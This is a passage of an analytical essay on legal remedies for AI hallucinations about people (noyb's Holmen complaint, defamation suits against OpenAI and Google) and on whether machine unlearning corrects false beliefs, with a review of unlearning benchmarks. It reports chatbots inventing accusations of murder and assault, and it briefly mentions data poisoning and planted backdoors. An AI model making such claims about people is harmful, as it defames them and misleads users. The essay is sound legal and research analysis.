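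The case has moved slowly. The procedural log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian authority attempted conciliation in May 2024. In June, OpenAI sent Schrems a reply about his data that noyb considered incomplete. In September, the authority decided that the case was not Austria's alone to handle, and by January 2025 it was with a complaints unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still described the complaint as pending in October 2026.

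### The man whom ChatGPT called a murderer

The second complaint was about a false murder accusation against Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, who has three sons and no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it generated a story in which he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, whose bodies were found in a pond in December 2020. In the story, he had also tried to kill his third son and was serving 21 years in prison.

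The story was invented, but Holmen's home town and the number and sex of his children were right. The age gap between the two boys was also close to the real one, according to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025. Holmen had already written to OpenAI and received a standard reply.

The complaint made three requests:

- OpenAI should delete the defamatory output and finetune its model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen.
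- OpenAI should restrict its use of his data during the investigation.
- The authority should consider a fine.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved its accuracy by adding online search. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) accepts that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began looking people up on the web. But it argues that the false data may still be inside the system, and that the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as well as data it shares.

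Ireland's commission took over as lead authority, and noyb's case page still showed the complaint as pending in late November 2026. No authority has yet decided whether adding a web search was enough.

### Why stopping the false answer may not correct the model

Blocking a name prevents a good deal of harm. A neighbour who types in Holmen's name gets no story about murder, which may be Holmen's main concern. But the block can fail when someone misspells the name or describes him without naming him. It also withholds true information about him and affects anyone else called Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

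A search changes what the model reads before answering. If a user switches the search off, or it returns nothing useful, the model relies on its weights. Possible fixes differ in whether they leave the error in those weights.

| Change | Likely answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Block his name | No answer | The model may still invent things when a question avoids the block |
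| Search the web first | A summary of what the search finds | The model may still invent things without a search |
| Finetune on facts about him | An accurate description | The model now holds more information about a private man |
| Train the model to admit ignorance | "I don't know" | The model may also decline questions it could have answered |

The complaint appears to request the third option, but to make the model accurate about Holmen, OpenAI would have to teach it about someone who has never been in the public eye. He might well prefer the fourth option, which would correct the model's general tendency to make up biographies and leave it with no information about him.

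It is also doubtful that the model had a stable false belief about Holmen, since one conversation can't establish that. It may have produced a different life story each time it was asked, in which case there was no single claim to correct. The wrong birthday is a slightly better candidate for a stable false belief, because ChatGPT repeatedly gave Schrems incorrect dates, though those may have varied too.

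Jansen stresses in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that hallucinations, the false statements a model makes up, are not copies of mistakes in the training data. If no web page ever called Holmen a murderer, there is no record to erase. This weakens the argument in noyb's statement that only retraining the whole model could make him certain the output is gone. A retrained model could invent a similar story, and it would have even less information about him if the developer had removed every true page. noyb's point about later training is stronger. ChatGPT's developer uses conversations as training data by default, so an invented story can become a real record that somebody needs to erase.

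Jansen also raises the prior question of whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data, and suggests that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. If a user asks for a crime story with Holmen as the villain, the result is fiction, but a reply to "who is he?" appears factual. The statement in the complaint would probably count as factual, and so as personal data. On the Hamburg authority's view, though, the model itself stores no personal data, so Holmen's right to accuracy would cover only the chatbot's output about him, and a reliable filter might satisfy it.

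### American defamation suits

Defamation law protects people and businesses against false statements that damage their reputation. In the United States, a private person usually has to show at least negligence. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A law known as Section 230 often protects American websites from liability for what their users write, but Volokh and Bambauer, discussing the current cases, argue that it does not cover text that an AI generates.

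*Walters v. OpenAI* seems to have been the first suit of this kind to reach judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, and its summary falsely stated that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host who supports gun rights, of embezzling money. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The first reason, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts. Tedone's *AI one year on* (2026) describes this as one of three independent grounds. The other two were that Walters failed to prove fault under either standard and failed to establish damages.

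The activist Robby Starbuck has sued Meta and Google. His case against Meta concerned a chatbot's false statement that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that Starbuck sued Google for $15 million in October 2025. Google responded that the issues mostly involved hallucinations in Bard, its earlier chatbot, and that it had addressed them in 2023. But the 22 statements in his complaint date from August to October 2025. Google's AI allegedly generated claims that he had sexually assaulted several women, lied about military service and shot a man in the leg, among other things. The accusations vary so much that correcting one would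 do little to prevent the others. If Starbuck's account is right, the fault is more like a distorted picture of him than a single factual error.

On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage a plaintiff needs only to show that success is possible, and the court must assume that his allegations are true (Adams, 2026). Starbuck said he had sent Google's lawyers two warnings before the 22 statements appeared. The warnings may have identified the falsehoods, and the responsible employees may have done nothing, which could amount to actual malice. In the Georgia case, by contrast, Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known its answer would probably be false.

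Starbuck also relied on the chatbot's statements about itself. It had supposedly said that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives disliked. Adams let both claims stand for now because nobody had yet gathered evidence about what information the system has about its own design. Assuming that the chatbot could report these things accurately is generous, given that it is accused of making things up, and Google can challenge that assumption later.

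Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a stronger case. It sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers had cancelled contracts after reading the false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Google said it had fixed the error, but a search in November 2025 still produced it.

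The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure and can point to lost business, including one contract worth $150,000. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court.

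### A stricter ruling in Munich

On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court granted a publishing house an interim injunction against Google, whose AI Overview had wrongly described the publisher as running subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026) notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court held Google directly liable for the statements. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, a similar answer had appeared after Google received a formal legal warning.

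Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports that the court rejected this because the overview was a complete statement in its own right and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. Google said it would appeal. Each breach of the injunction can cost up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*.

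Warnings to users helped OpenAI in Georgia but not Google in Munich, and the Delaware court has postponed the question until it knows what users saw. A warning might make a reader more careful, but it doesn't change the model, and an injunction doesn't necessarily change it either. Google could comply with an injunction by showing no AI Overview for searches about the publisher, even if the system would generate the same accusation again if someone turned the summaries back on.

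### Accuracy duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems without waiting for a false statement about anybody. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, assessing people's credit and some medical devices. Two of its articles bear on what a model has learned:

- **Article 10** requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps against them.
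- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. The developer must state the level in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the developer must also protect the system against data poisoning, which is what the vitamin seller was attempting.

The Act as adopted set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

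A medical tool built to recommend treatments could fall under these rules. A general chatbot that answers a patient's question probably wouldn't, because its developer didn't intend it as a medical device. A regulated tool could still keep the false belief about the vitamin. If a test has 10,000 questions and 50 concern this vitamin, getting all 50 wrong lowers the score by only half a percentage point. The duty concerns the system's general performance, so a patient can't rely on it to make any particular answer correct.

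### When a model has learned a stereotype

Discrimination law applies to some general beliefs, but only through how people use them. Suppose a model has learned that engineers are men, and an employer uses it to choose whom to interview. The model selects 50% of the male applicants and 30% of equally qualified women. Under EU equality law, a practice that looks neutral but puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

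The employer can fix this by dropping the tool or changing how it ranks people. Neither remedy requires the model to stop associating engineering with men. The same stereotype in a model that only writes poems may not break any discrimination law.

The law can also forbid the use of an accurate generalization. In 2011 the EU's highest court, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, struck down a rule that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on statistics. The ruling did not depend on the statistics being wrong. Because discrimination law aims at fair treatment, a company could break it by relying on a model with perfectly accurate beliefs.

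### Can anyone demand the truth about a vitamin?

None of these laws gives the patient a general right to a model that is accurate about vitamins. The claim isn't personal data about him, and it doesn't defame him. The manufacturer of his prescribed drug might have a case if the chatbot's output described the drug as poisonous, since businesses can sue over false statements that harm their trade. The manufacturer would have much weaker grounds for complaint about praise for a useless vitamin.

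EU consumer law bans traders from falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness. That rule would fit well if the vitamin seller ran the chatbot and used it to promote the pills. But it probably doesn't cover a company that runs a general chatbot and doesn't sell the vitamin.

If the patient stopped taking his drug and became ill, he might claim compensation, but an Austrian case from 2021 would make that harder. A reader had a toxic reaction after a newspaper advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The EU's highest court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under its recitals, information is still not a product, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice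 is a defect in the software or just wrong information. Even if the patient won, he would receive money, but the model could go on recommending the vitamin.

There are decent reasons for this gap. A right to accurate general statements would require a court or regulator to decide what is true. That is easy enough when a vitamin has failed several good trials, but much harder for a disputed question in economics or history. Medical advice also changes with the evidence. But the gap means a model can mislead thousands of patients, and none of them has a right to make the company correct it.

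### Deletion and correction compared

| | Deletion | Correction of a statement about someone | Duties on high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may demand it | The person in the data, or the owner of the copyright | The person concerned, or in defamation law also a business | Regulators, though anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to them |
| What triggers it | A ground in Article 17 or an infringing copy, even if the content is true | Inaccurate personal data, or a false and damaging statement, usually with some fault in US law | Putting the system on the EU market or into use |
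| What must change | The files or outputs, and the weights if they hold the data or a copy | The inaccurate data or the false output, and it may be enough to remove them | The quality of the data and the system's overall accuracy |
| What proves compliance | For personal data, evidence that people can no longer obtain it from the files or the model | No settled test for models | Technical documentation, tests and a declared level of accuracy |
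| What a failure costs | GDPR fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, or copyright damages | The same maximum GDPR fines, or defamation damages and penalties for breaching an injunction | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

In both GDPR columns, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts. The same rule applies to large companies under the AI Act.

Correction law is narrower than deletion law because it covers only false statements, but broader because it lets Holmen complain about a story that was never in the training data. Even so, the two often lead to the same remedy. A company that removes a false statement, so that the model gives no answer, has a good argument that it has complied with the accuracy principle, and it has probably ended the defamation. Article 16 comes closest to requiring a true answer instead, but it covers only facts about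 the person requesting the correction. It does not clearly require the model to draw the right conclusions from the corrected fact when answering other questions.

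## Whether correcting a belief reduces to erasing data

European law often lets a company deal with a false statement about someone by removing it. Perhaps, then, correcting a belief is only a thorough kind of erasure. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. A false belief in a model comes from identifiable training data.
2. Erasing all of that data yields a model without the belief.
3. A model without the false belief holds the true view, or none.

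If so, correcting the vitamin claim is the same job as removing the woman's address, with a longer list of pages.

This view is attractive partly because the company would need only one goal and one kind of reference model. It would have to judge that certain articles are false, but it would not have to write out everything a model should believe about the vitamin. Erasing data also does sometimes correct a belief. A classifier retrained without any of the white-patch pictures loses the backdoor and again classifies pictures by their content. NPO restored most of the true answers in the main *RESTOR* test. In both cases somebody had planted the falsehood, the developer had every planted example, and the truth was still available elsewhere.

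Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Correcting a belief requires an accurate view, so erasing data succeeds only if it leaves the model with one. Having no view may be enough for a man falsely accused of fraud, but a patient deciding whether to stop taking his drug needs accurate information.

### Beliefs that no page contains

A model can infer something false from accurate training data. Suppose the data correctly report that patients with a certain disease have low levels of a particular vitamin, and that vitamin C cures scurvy. The model might infer that the vitamin cures the disease, when in fact the disease lowers the vitamin level. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that models finetuned on data that only implied some information could state it outright and use it in other tasks. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*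 (2026) describes models that draw new conclusions from known facts using statistical rules that don't always hold.

A defender could reply that the true pages are also identifiable training data. But thorough erasure would then delete accurate reports about blood levels and scurvy, so the model would lose several truths along with the one falsehood.

Some false statements have even less of a source. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. They prove that a base model, one that has not yet had its training as an assistant, will tend to make such errors even if its training text contains none. The proof compares writing statements with the easier task of sorting them into valid ones and errors:

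error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. δ is usually small after this stage of training. If a birthday appears nowhere in the data, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the sorting is close to guesswork and the misclassification rate is near 1/2. Since |V| / |E| is 1/364, the error rate must be close to 100% when δ is small.

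An answer that changes each time isn't a stable belief, so the defender could save the premise by leaving out invented answers. But that would leave out much of what people want corrected, possibly including the false story that Arve Hjalmar Holmen murdered his sons.

### How much data would have to go

Even the source of a simple, true fact is hard to isolate. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, at points early in training when the models had just learned certain facts. For a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", they replaced every document in the latest batch of data that mentioned both Paris and France, then repeated that stretch of training. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped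 completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was 17.3% to 43.7% of the batch.

Earlier batches may have supplied some of the surviving knowledge. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Under the Influence* by training small models from scratch on English Wikipedia. Their full model knew 20.5% of 3,221 facts, or about 660. They then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a known fact and, for less common names, sentences that mentioned only one half. A new model trained on the rest failed on only 261 of those known facts. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky, since it chose from a fixed list, and the filter will have missed some sentences. But when Sindlinger and colleagues estimated which sentences had most influenced the full model's answers, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one half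 of the fact and 19% mentioned both.

The defender then has to say what "all of that data" means. It could mean the pages that state the claim, but erasing those may leave the belief in place, and in practice a developer may not have a complete list of them, as with the vitamin articles. It could also mean everything that supports the belief. Erasing all of that works almost by definition, but nobody could list it.

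### What is left when the belief has gone

The true view returns only if something in the remaining data supports it. Otherwise the argument relies on the model having no view, which is less safe than it sounds because a language model has no blank state. Its probabilities for the next word always add up to one, so "I don't know" is an answer like any other, and the model must have learned to give it. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual tests discourage this answer. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a mistake or an admission of ignorance, so even a blind guess at a birthday, right once in 365 times, scores more on average than "I don't know".

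Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, measured how often models decline to answer, or express uncertainty, about biology they are supposed to have forgotten. The original model did so on 1.85% of questions. After RMU, which removed the knowledge fairly well by their tests, the rate was 1.36%, and the model could give misleading or invented answers instead. Adding refusal training raised the rate to 63.41%, but when asked each question twice, the model declined both times on only 26.17%. With their own method, which pushes the model's internal activity on forgotten topics towards the pattern it shows when refusing, the model declined both times on 45.42%.

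Retraining doesn't reliably help either. In one example from *Confess What You Know* (2026), the retrained reference model answered a question about the fictional author Hsiao Yun-Hwa with meaningless repetition. One version of the unlearning method invented a wrong detail about her, and only the full version expressed uncertainty. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), which studies unlearning as a way to stop models inventing software packages, describes the underlying dilemma that aggressive unlearning makes a model less useful, while cautious unlearning leaves it filling the gap with new fabrications.

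Erasing the articles and then teaching the model the truth is sensible, but the teaching does the correcting. Erasure is not always needed, since Slocum and colleagues got models to adopt new claims without removing the pages that contradicted them. A doctor who has changed her mind about a treatment still remembers why she used to prescribe it, and that memory probably makes her a better doctor. Removing the old material may help when a model keeps its old answers in old contexts, as in *OFFSIDE*, but it is one of several tools for correction.

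### Erasing a record by overwriting it

Erasing data could also reduce to correcting a belief, with a company erasing a record by editing the model to give a different answer. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) tests whether model editing can compete with ordinary unlearning methods. Two of its measures are the word overlap between the model's answer and the true one and the probability the model assigns to the true answer.

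Suppose the woman lives at 14 Elm Street, and the company edits the model to answer "9 Mill Lane", an address it made up. The probabilities might be:

| Answer | Original model (%) | Retrained reference (%) | Edited model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Elm Street | 90 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 Mill Lane | 0.1 | 0.1 | 95 |

A test that looks only for the true address would score the edited model above the retrained one. Record erasure compares the two models on every answer. With the earlier ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the edited model may answer "9 Mill Lane" at most about 1.1% of the time (1.105 × 0.001 + 0.01). It gives that answer 95% of the time, so it fails badly.

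The model has also acquired a false belief about a real woman, so the company that set out to solve a privacy problem now has a belief to correct as well. Gu and colleagues argue more generally that giving users a plausible substitute misleads them more than openly admitting uncertainty.

The real address may still be in the model. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), the editing methods ROME and MEMIT work by diverting the model's attention from the old fact, which stays in the weights. After training on a few edits, a mask that blocks a small number of weights could bring back the original answers for other edited facts too.

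Overwriting would work better if the company trained the model to give each answer as often as the retrained reference does, including the 5% of lucky guesses. The model would then pass the comparison on the questions used in that training. But the company would need to know the reference's probabilities, and the surest way to learn them is to retrain.

### Three senses of forgetting

Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, start from what people are owed when they ask a machine to forget. They distinguish three senses:

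- **Never knowing**, or forgetting so exactly that the system might never have known. Retraining achieves this.
- **Forgetting imperfectly**, as the faster unlearning methods do, with some risk that the material resurfaces.
- **Knowing but not acting on it**, which is suppression by filters or refusals.

If a person objects to a system having the information at all, only a system that never learned it will satisfy her. Aslam and colleagues compare her to a citizen whose state has recorded everyone's movements and promises never to look at the records. However firm the promise, the state shouldn't have them. Suppression may still be enough for content moderation and some kinds of public information.

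They also rely on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Nobody can fairly demand that a friend delete an embarrassing memory, because people can't do that. Developers can retrain, so the demand is more reasonable when made of them. Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but left in the work of artists who had objected. This shows that a company can achieve exact forgetting when it wants to, though retraining once for a new release is far cheaper than retraining for every request. They mainly recommend that developers say which sense they are aiming at and justify any choice weaker than never knowing.

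This framework works well for the woman and the novelist, but it doesn't cover the patient, because all three senses describe ignorance or silence. Aslam and colleagues suggest that a disposition to forget information one recognizes as false can be an intellectual virtue. But it is often better to remember both the claim and that it is false.

### Six hard cases

The table shows what each treatment would do in six cases. Bold marks the one that seems to be wanted.

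| Case | Record erasure | Concept removal | Suppression | Belief correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false accusation against a private man | **The accusation goes, if the known posts are its only source** | The same result | The accusation stays in the weights | The model denies an accusation few people have heard |
| A retracted study | Papers that cite it still carry its finding | The model can't warn anyone about it | The same problem | **The model knows the finding and the retraction** |
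| A drug that used to be on sale | The result depends on which pages go | The model doesn't know the drug | The model won't discuss it | **The model knows when and why sales stopped** |
| The belief that an engineer must be a man | Deleting a few pages changes little | Nobody can list the examples | The answers are polite and the choices biased | **The model stops guessing sex from occupation** |
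| An artist's style | Other people's imitations remain | **The model can't imitate the style** | The model declines to imitate it | There is nothing false to correct |
| Instructions for making a weapon | Other sources remain | **The skill goes, perhaps with some useful chemistry** | The model declines until someone finds a way round | There is nothing false to correct |

Aslam and colleagues describe a hypothetical man called Dorian, whom anonymous forum posts accuse of fraud. The posts have since disappeared from the web, but a model learned them and mentions them even in answers to unrelated questions about him. He wants the model to retain the facts that he is an entrepreneur and a skilled gardener. Erasure suits him because the posts are few and the accusation never spread. If it had been national news, followed by an acquittal, he would be better off if the model had information about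 the acquittal.

Someone will eventually paste a retracted study into the chatbot and ask whether to trust it, and a model that has forgotten the study will lack the information it needs to warn them. But if the paper also printed patients' names without their consent, the names need to be erased regardless of how the finding is handled.

Vioxx is a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of severe risks to the heart. Gu and colleagues call unlearning such outdated knowledge essential, and show that a model's output is a made-up description of the drug after one unlearning method and repeated symbols after another. But someone who finds an old packet needs the warning, so adding a date to the fact matters more than deleting it. Triantafillou and colleagues list outdated data among the things to remove example by example, which works only if newer pages report the change. Not every outdated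 fact should be updated, either. Mr González's debt notices were also once accurate, and he wanted people to stop finding them.

Stereotypes are the most awkward beliefs to correct by deletion, because deleting every page about engineers would leave a model with little information about engineering. Nadkarni and colleagues instead edited documents that mentioned a profession on which the model was biased. They swapped the stereotyped pronouns, "he" for "she" or the reverse, and repeated part of the training. Both models then showed less bias in working out whom a pronoun referred to. But a model trained on such pages might learn, wrongly, that most engineers are women, so this isn't quite a correction. The accurate view is that most engineers are men, but that this is very weak evidence of any particular engineer's gender.

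The artist may object to the use of her pictures without permission, in which case she wants them erased, even if the model can still imitate her from other people's copies. But if she objects to losing commissions, she wants the model to lose its ability to imitate her, and a reliable refusal might satisfy her. Yoon and colleagues raise a similar question of scope about weapons, asking whether forgetting how to make a bomb covers only step-by-step instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry. Teaching the model false instructions would be a strange form of correction, and it could injure a chemist who asked an innocent question.

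### Rare facts and connected knowledge

More generally, unlearning arguably suits rare facts and not broad abilities, because most dangerous abilities are also useful. Writing secure code requires understanding the weaknesses that attackers exploit, and the pharmacology that helps a doctor choose a dose would also help a poisoner.

The argument also applies to plain facts when they are connected. If A and B together imply C, a model that has learned A and B and can reason will infer C again after C is removed. Suppose the model learns from one page that the woman lives above the village bakery, and from another the bakery's address. To keep her address out of the model, the company could remove one of those facts, but other people may need it. It could weaken the model's reasoning in general, but that would ruin the product. Or it could train the model not to make this one inference, but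 a reworded question or a little further training might undo that. The problem should get worse as models get better at reasoning.

Some evidence from model editing supports this view. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) arranges facts in hierarchies, from general "root" facts down to specific "leaf" facts, and finds that leaf facts are the easiest to change. For biology, at the largest training size tested, edits to leaf facts were 40.5% accurate and edits to root facts 20.3%. The gap was usually smaller at other sizes, and in one physics test root edits were slightly more accurate. The support is indirect because these edits replaced facts rather than removing them.

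The argument seems broadly right about removal, but rare facts are also the ones that models are most likely to get wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model can be expected to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays. A developer who cleanly removes a rare fact may therefore get a confident guess in its place.

Connections between facts might be an advantage when correcting beliefs. A model that can infer C from A and B could also infer the truth once A and B are right. *KnowledgeSmith* reports that changes to general facts affect specific facts more strongly than changes to specific facts affect general ones. If that holds for large models, teaching a model what counts as evidence of a cure would do more good than correcting its beliefs about vitamins one at a time. The experiments of Hase and colleagues, in which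 editing a fact almost never changed the facts that depended on it, are a reason not to count on this.

### One word with qualifiers

Even if the goals differ this much, researchers could keep "unlearning" as a general name and add a qualifier, such as "data unlearning" or "behaviour unlearning". The word is already widely used, and new names would take years to catch on.

Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, provided each qualifier specifies what a method promises and which reference model it must match. They worry about evidence, because researchers sometimes state their goal as deleting data but then report only that the model's answers no longer overlap with the forbidden text. A model that refuses every question would achieve the same result, so a qualifier that permits this mismatch does not make the goal any clearer.

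Triantafillou and colleagues object in particular to the pair "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Both start from a set of examples, and the outcome can vary so much that it is unclear whether "data unlearning" refers to the input or the result. They argue that a shared vocabulary, though hard to establish, would be better than having each paper describe its own setting, because it would let researchers compare results and choose suitable tests.

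Both replies are stronger objections to vague qualifiers than to the general name, and a qualifier that named the reference model would mostly answer them. The name fits belief correction less well, because "unlearning" suggests that success means removing something. A company could truthfully announce that it had completed "data unlearning" for all 1,000 vitamin articles, but the doctor would still have to test the chatbot to find out what it now tells her patients.

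## Whether one benchmark can measure both

The woman, the novelist and the doctor each need evidence that a change to the model worked. Researchers mostly get such evidence from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with scoring rules. If one benchmark could serve all three, the company would need only one set of tests. The four best-known benchmarks all measure some kind of removal, but what counts as a good score differs between them.

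### How TOFU compares a model with its reference

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They finetuned one model on all 200 authors and a reference model on all but the 2, 10 or 20 that the first model would have to forget. Because no other text mentions these invented authors, the reference can stand in for a fully retrained model and takes a tiny fraction of the compute to produce.

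For each question about a forgotten author, they calculate a truth ratio:

R = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)) / P(right answer)^(1/length)

P is the probability the model gives to the whole answer, and length is the number of tokens in it. The exponent keeps answers from scoring lower just because they are long. The average covers five wrong answers. The right answer is a paraphrase, because the model may have memorized the exact wording of the original.

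One question is which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and one wrong answer is romance. Suppose a model trained on text about her gives the right answer a length-adjusted probability of 0.80 and the wrong answers an average of 0.20. Its truth ratio is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. If unlearning changes these figures to 0.40 and 0.36, the ratio rises to 0.90.

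No particular ratio counts as success. Maini and colleagues collect the ratios for all the forgotten questions, do the same for the reference, and compare the two collections with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

D = max |F_unlearned(r) − F_reference(r)|

F(r) is the share of ratios at or below r, and D is the largest gap between the unlearned model's share and the reference's at any r. Suppose there are 40 questions about two authors, and 30 of the unlearned model's ratios are at or below 0.5, but only 10 of the reference's are. If the gap is no larger at any other r, D is 0.5. TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as D if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. It is below 0.001 in this example, and would be close to 1 if D were 0.1.

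None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried reached a score of 0.05 when used to make a model forget two authors. When there were more authors to forget, some models scored well but had become unusable.

### What counts as a good score in MUSE, RWKU and WMDP

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter books, using six criteria. Three reflect what a data owner might want: the model should not recite the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three matter to the company: the model should stay useful, and the unlearning method should handle large forget sets and successive requests.

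For the privacy criterion, they run a membership inference test on the unlearned model and on a retrained one, and compare the results:

PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

The privacy target is zero, give or take 5%, so a model can fail by forgetting too much as well as too little. Recitation and question answering are instead scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and lower is better for material the model should forget. On the news articles, the retrained model scored 20.8 for recitation and 33.1 for questions. Gradient ascent scored 0 on both, which Lee and colleagues count as a success, but it also scored 0 on questions about the articles it was supposed to keep. Yet it came closer to the privacy target than any of the other seven methods, at 5.2%.

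*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on 200 famous people, including Stephen King, about whom many models can already answer questions. An unlearning method receives only the model and the person's name, with no forget set. The benchmark does not compare the result with a retrained model. On questions about the person, less word overlap with the true answers is better. More than 11,000 further questions cover neighbouring facts. After unlearning King, a model should be unable to answer who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still be able to answer who played Jack Torrance in the film.

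*RWKU* also tests general truthfulness and factual accuracy, and the results show that the forget score is a poor guide to what replaced the old answers. On Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent and a method that rewards made-up descriptions both cut the forget score from 79.6 to 41.9. Accuracy on unrelated trivia barely changed with gradient ascent (from 53.5 to 52.5) but fell to 25.8 with the made-up descriptions.

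*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) contains about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The paper's unlearning method cut the accuracy of the model Zephyr-7B on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need.

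| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Comparison | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Some invented authors | A model finetuned without them | No detectable difference |
| MUSE | News articles or novels | A model finetuned without them | No difference on privacy, low word overlap elsewhere |
| RWKU | Famous people | The original model | Low word overlap |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge | The original model and guessing | Accuracy near 25% |

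Yoon and colleagues interpret the four benchmarks in much the same way. They think TOFU comes close to testing record erasure, MUSE does so only in its privacy score, RWKU tests whether suppression holds up under varied questions, and WMDP measures the suppression of a capability. They add that several later studies use TOFU's questions without its reference and count a missing answer as a success.

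The benchmark papers mostly support this. Yoon and colleagues invert the truth ratio when they describe it as the right answer relative to the wrong ones, but this doesn't affect their argument. Their criticism of *MUSE* is also a little harsh, because Lee and colleagues report the retrained model's word overlap and express each method's result relative to it. The objection still holds, though, because a method isn't penalized for scoring far below the retrained model.

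Their label for WMDP is more debatable. Li, Pan and colleagues want a method that uses a limited sample to remove a whole field of knowledge, which is concept removal. They also checked for hidden knowledge with probes, which did only slightly better than guessing. Even so, 25% may be the wrong target. A model that never studied biological weapons could still use ordinary biology to rule out some options, so it might score 35%. And a model that scored 10% would have to recognize the right answers to avoid them.

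RWKU and MUSE also use membership inference in contradictory ways. Under RWKU, the loss on text about the forgotten person should be much higher than on unrelated text. Under MUSE, an abnormally high loss would count against the method because it reveals that the company removed something. The two benchmarks would therefore score some models differently, even though both measure removal.

### One question, four replies

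None of the four benchmarks directly measures belief correction. Suppose a tester used them for this and asked the company's model whether the vitamin cures the disease. The model could decline to answer, correctly say that trials found no benefit, recommend a useless herb instead, or repeat the old claim.

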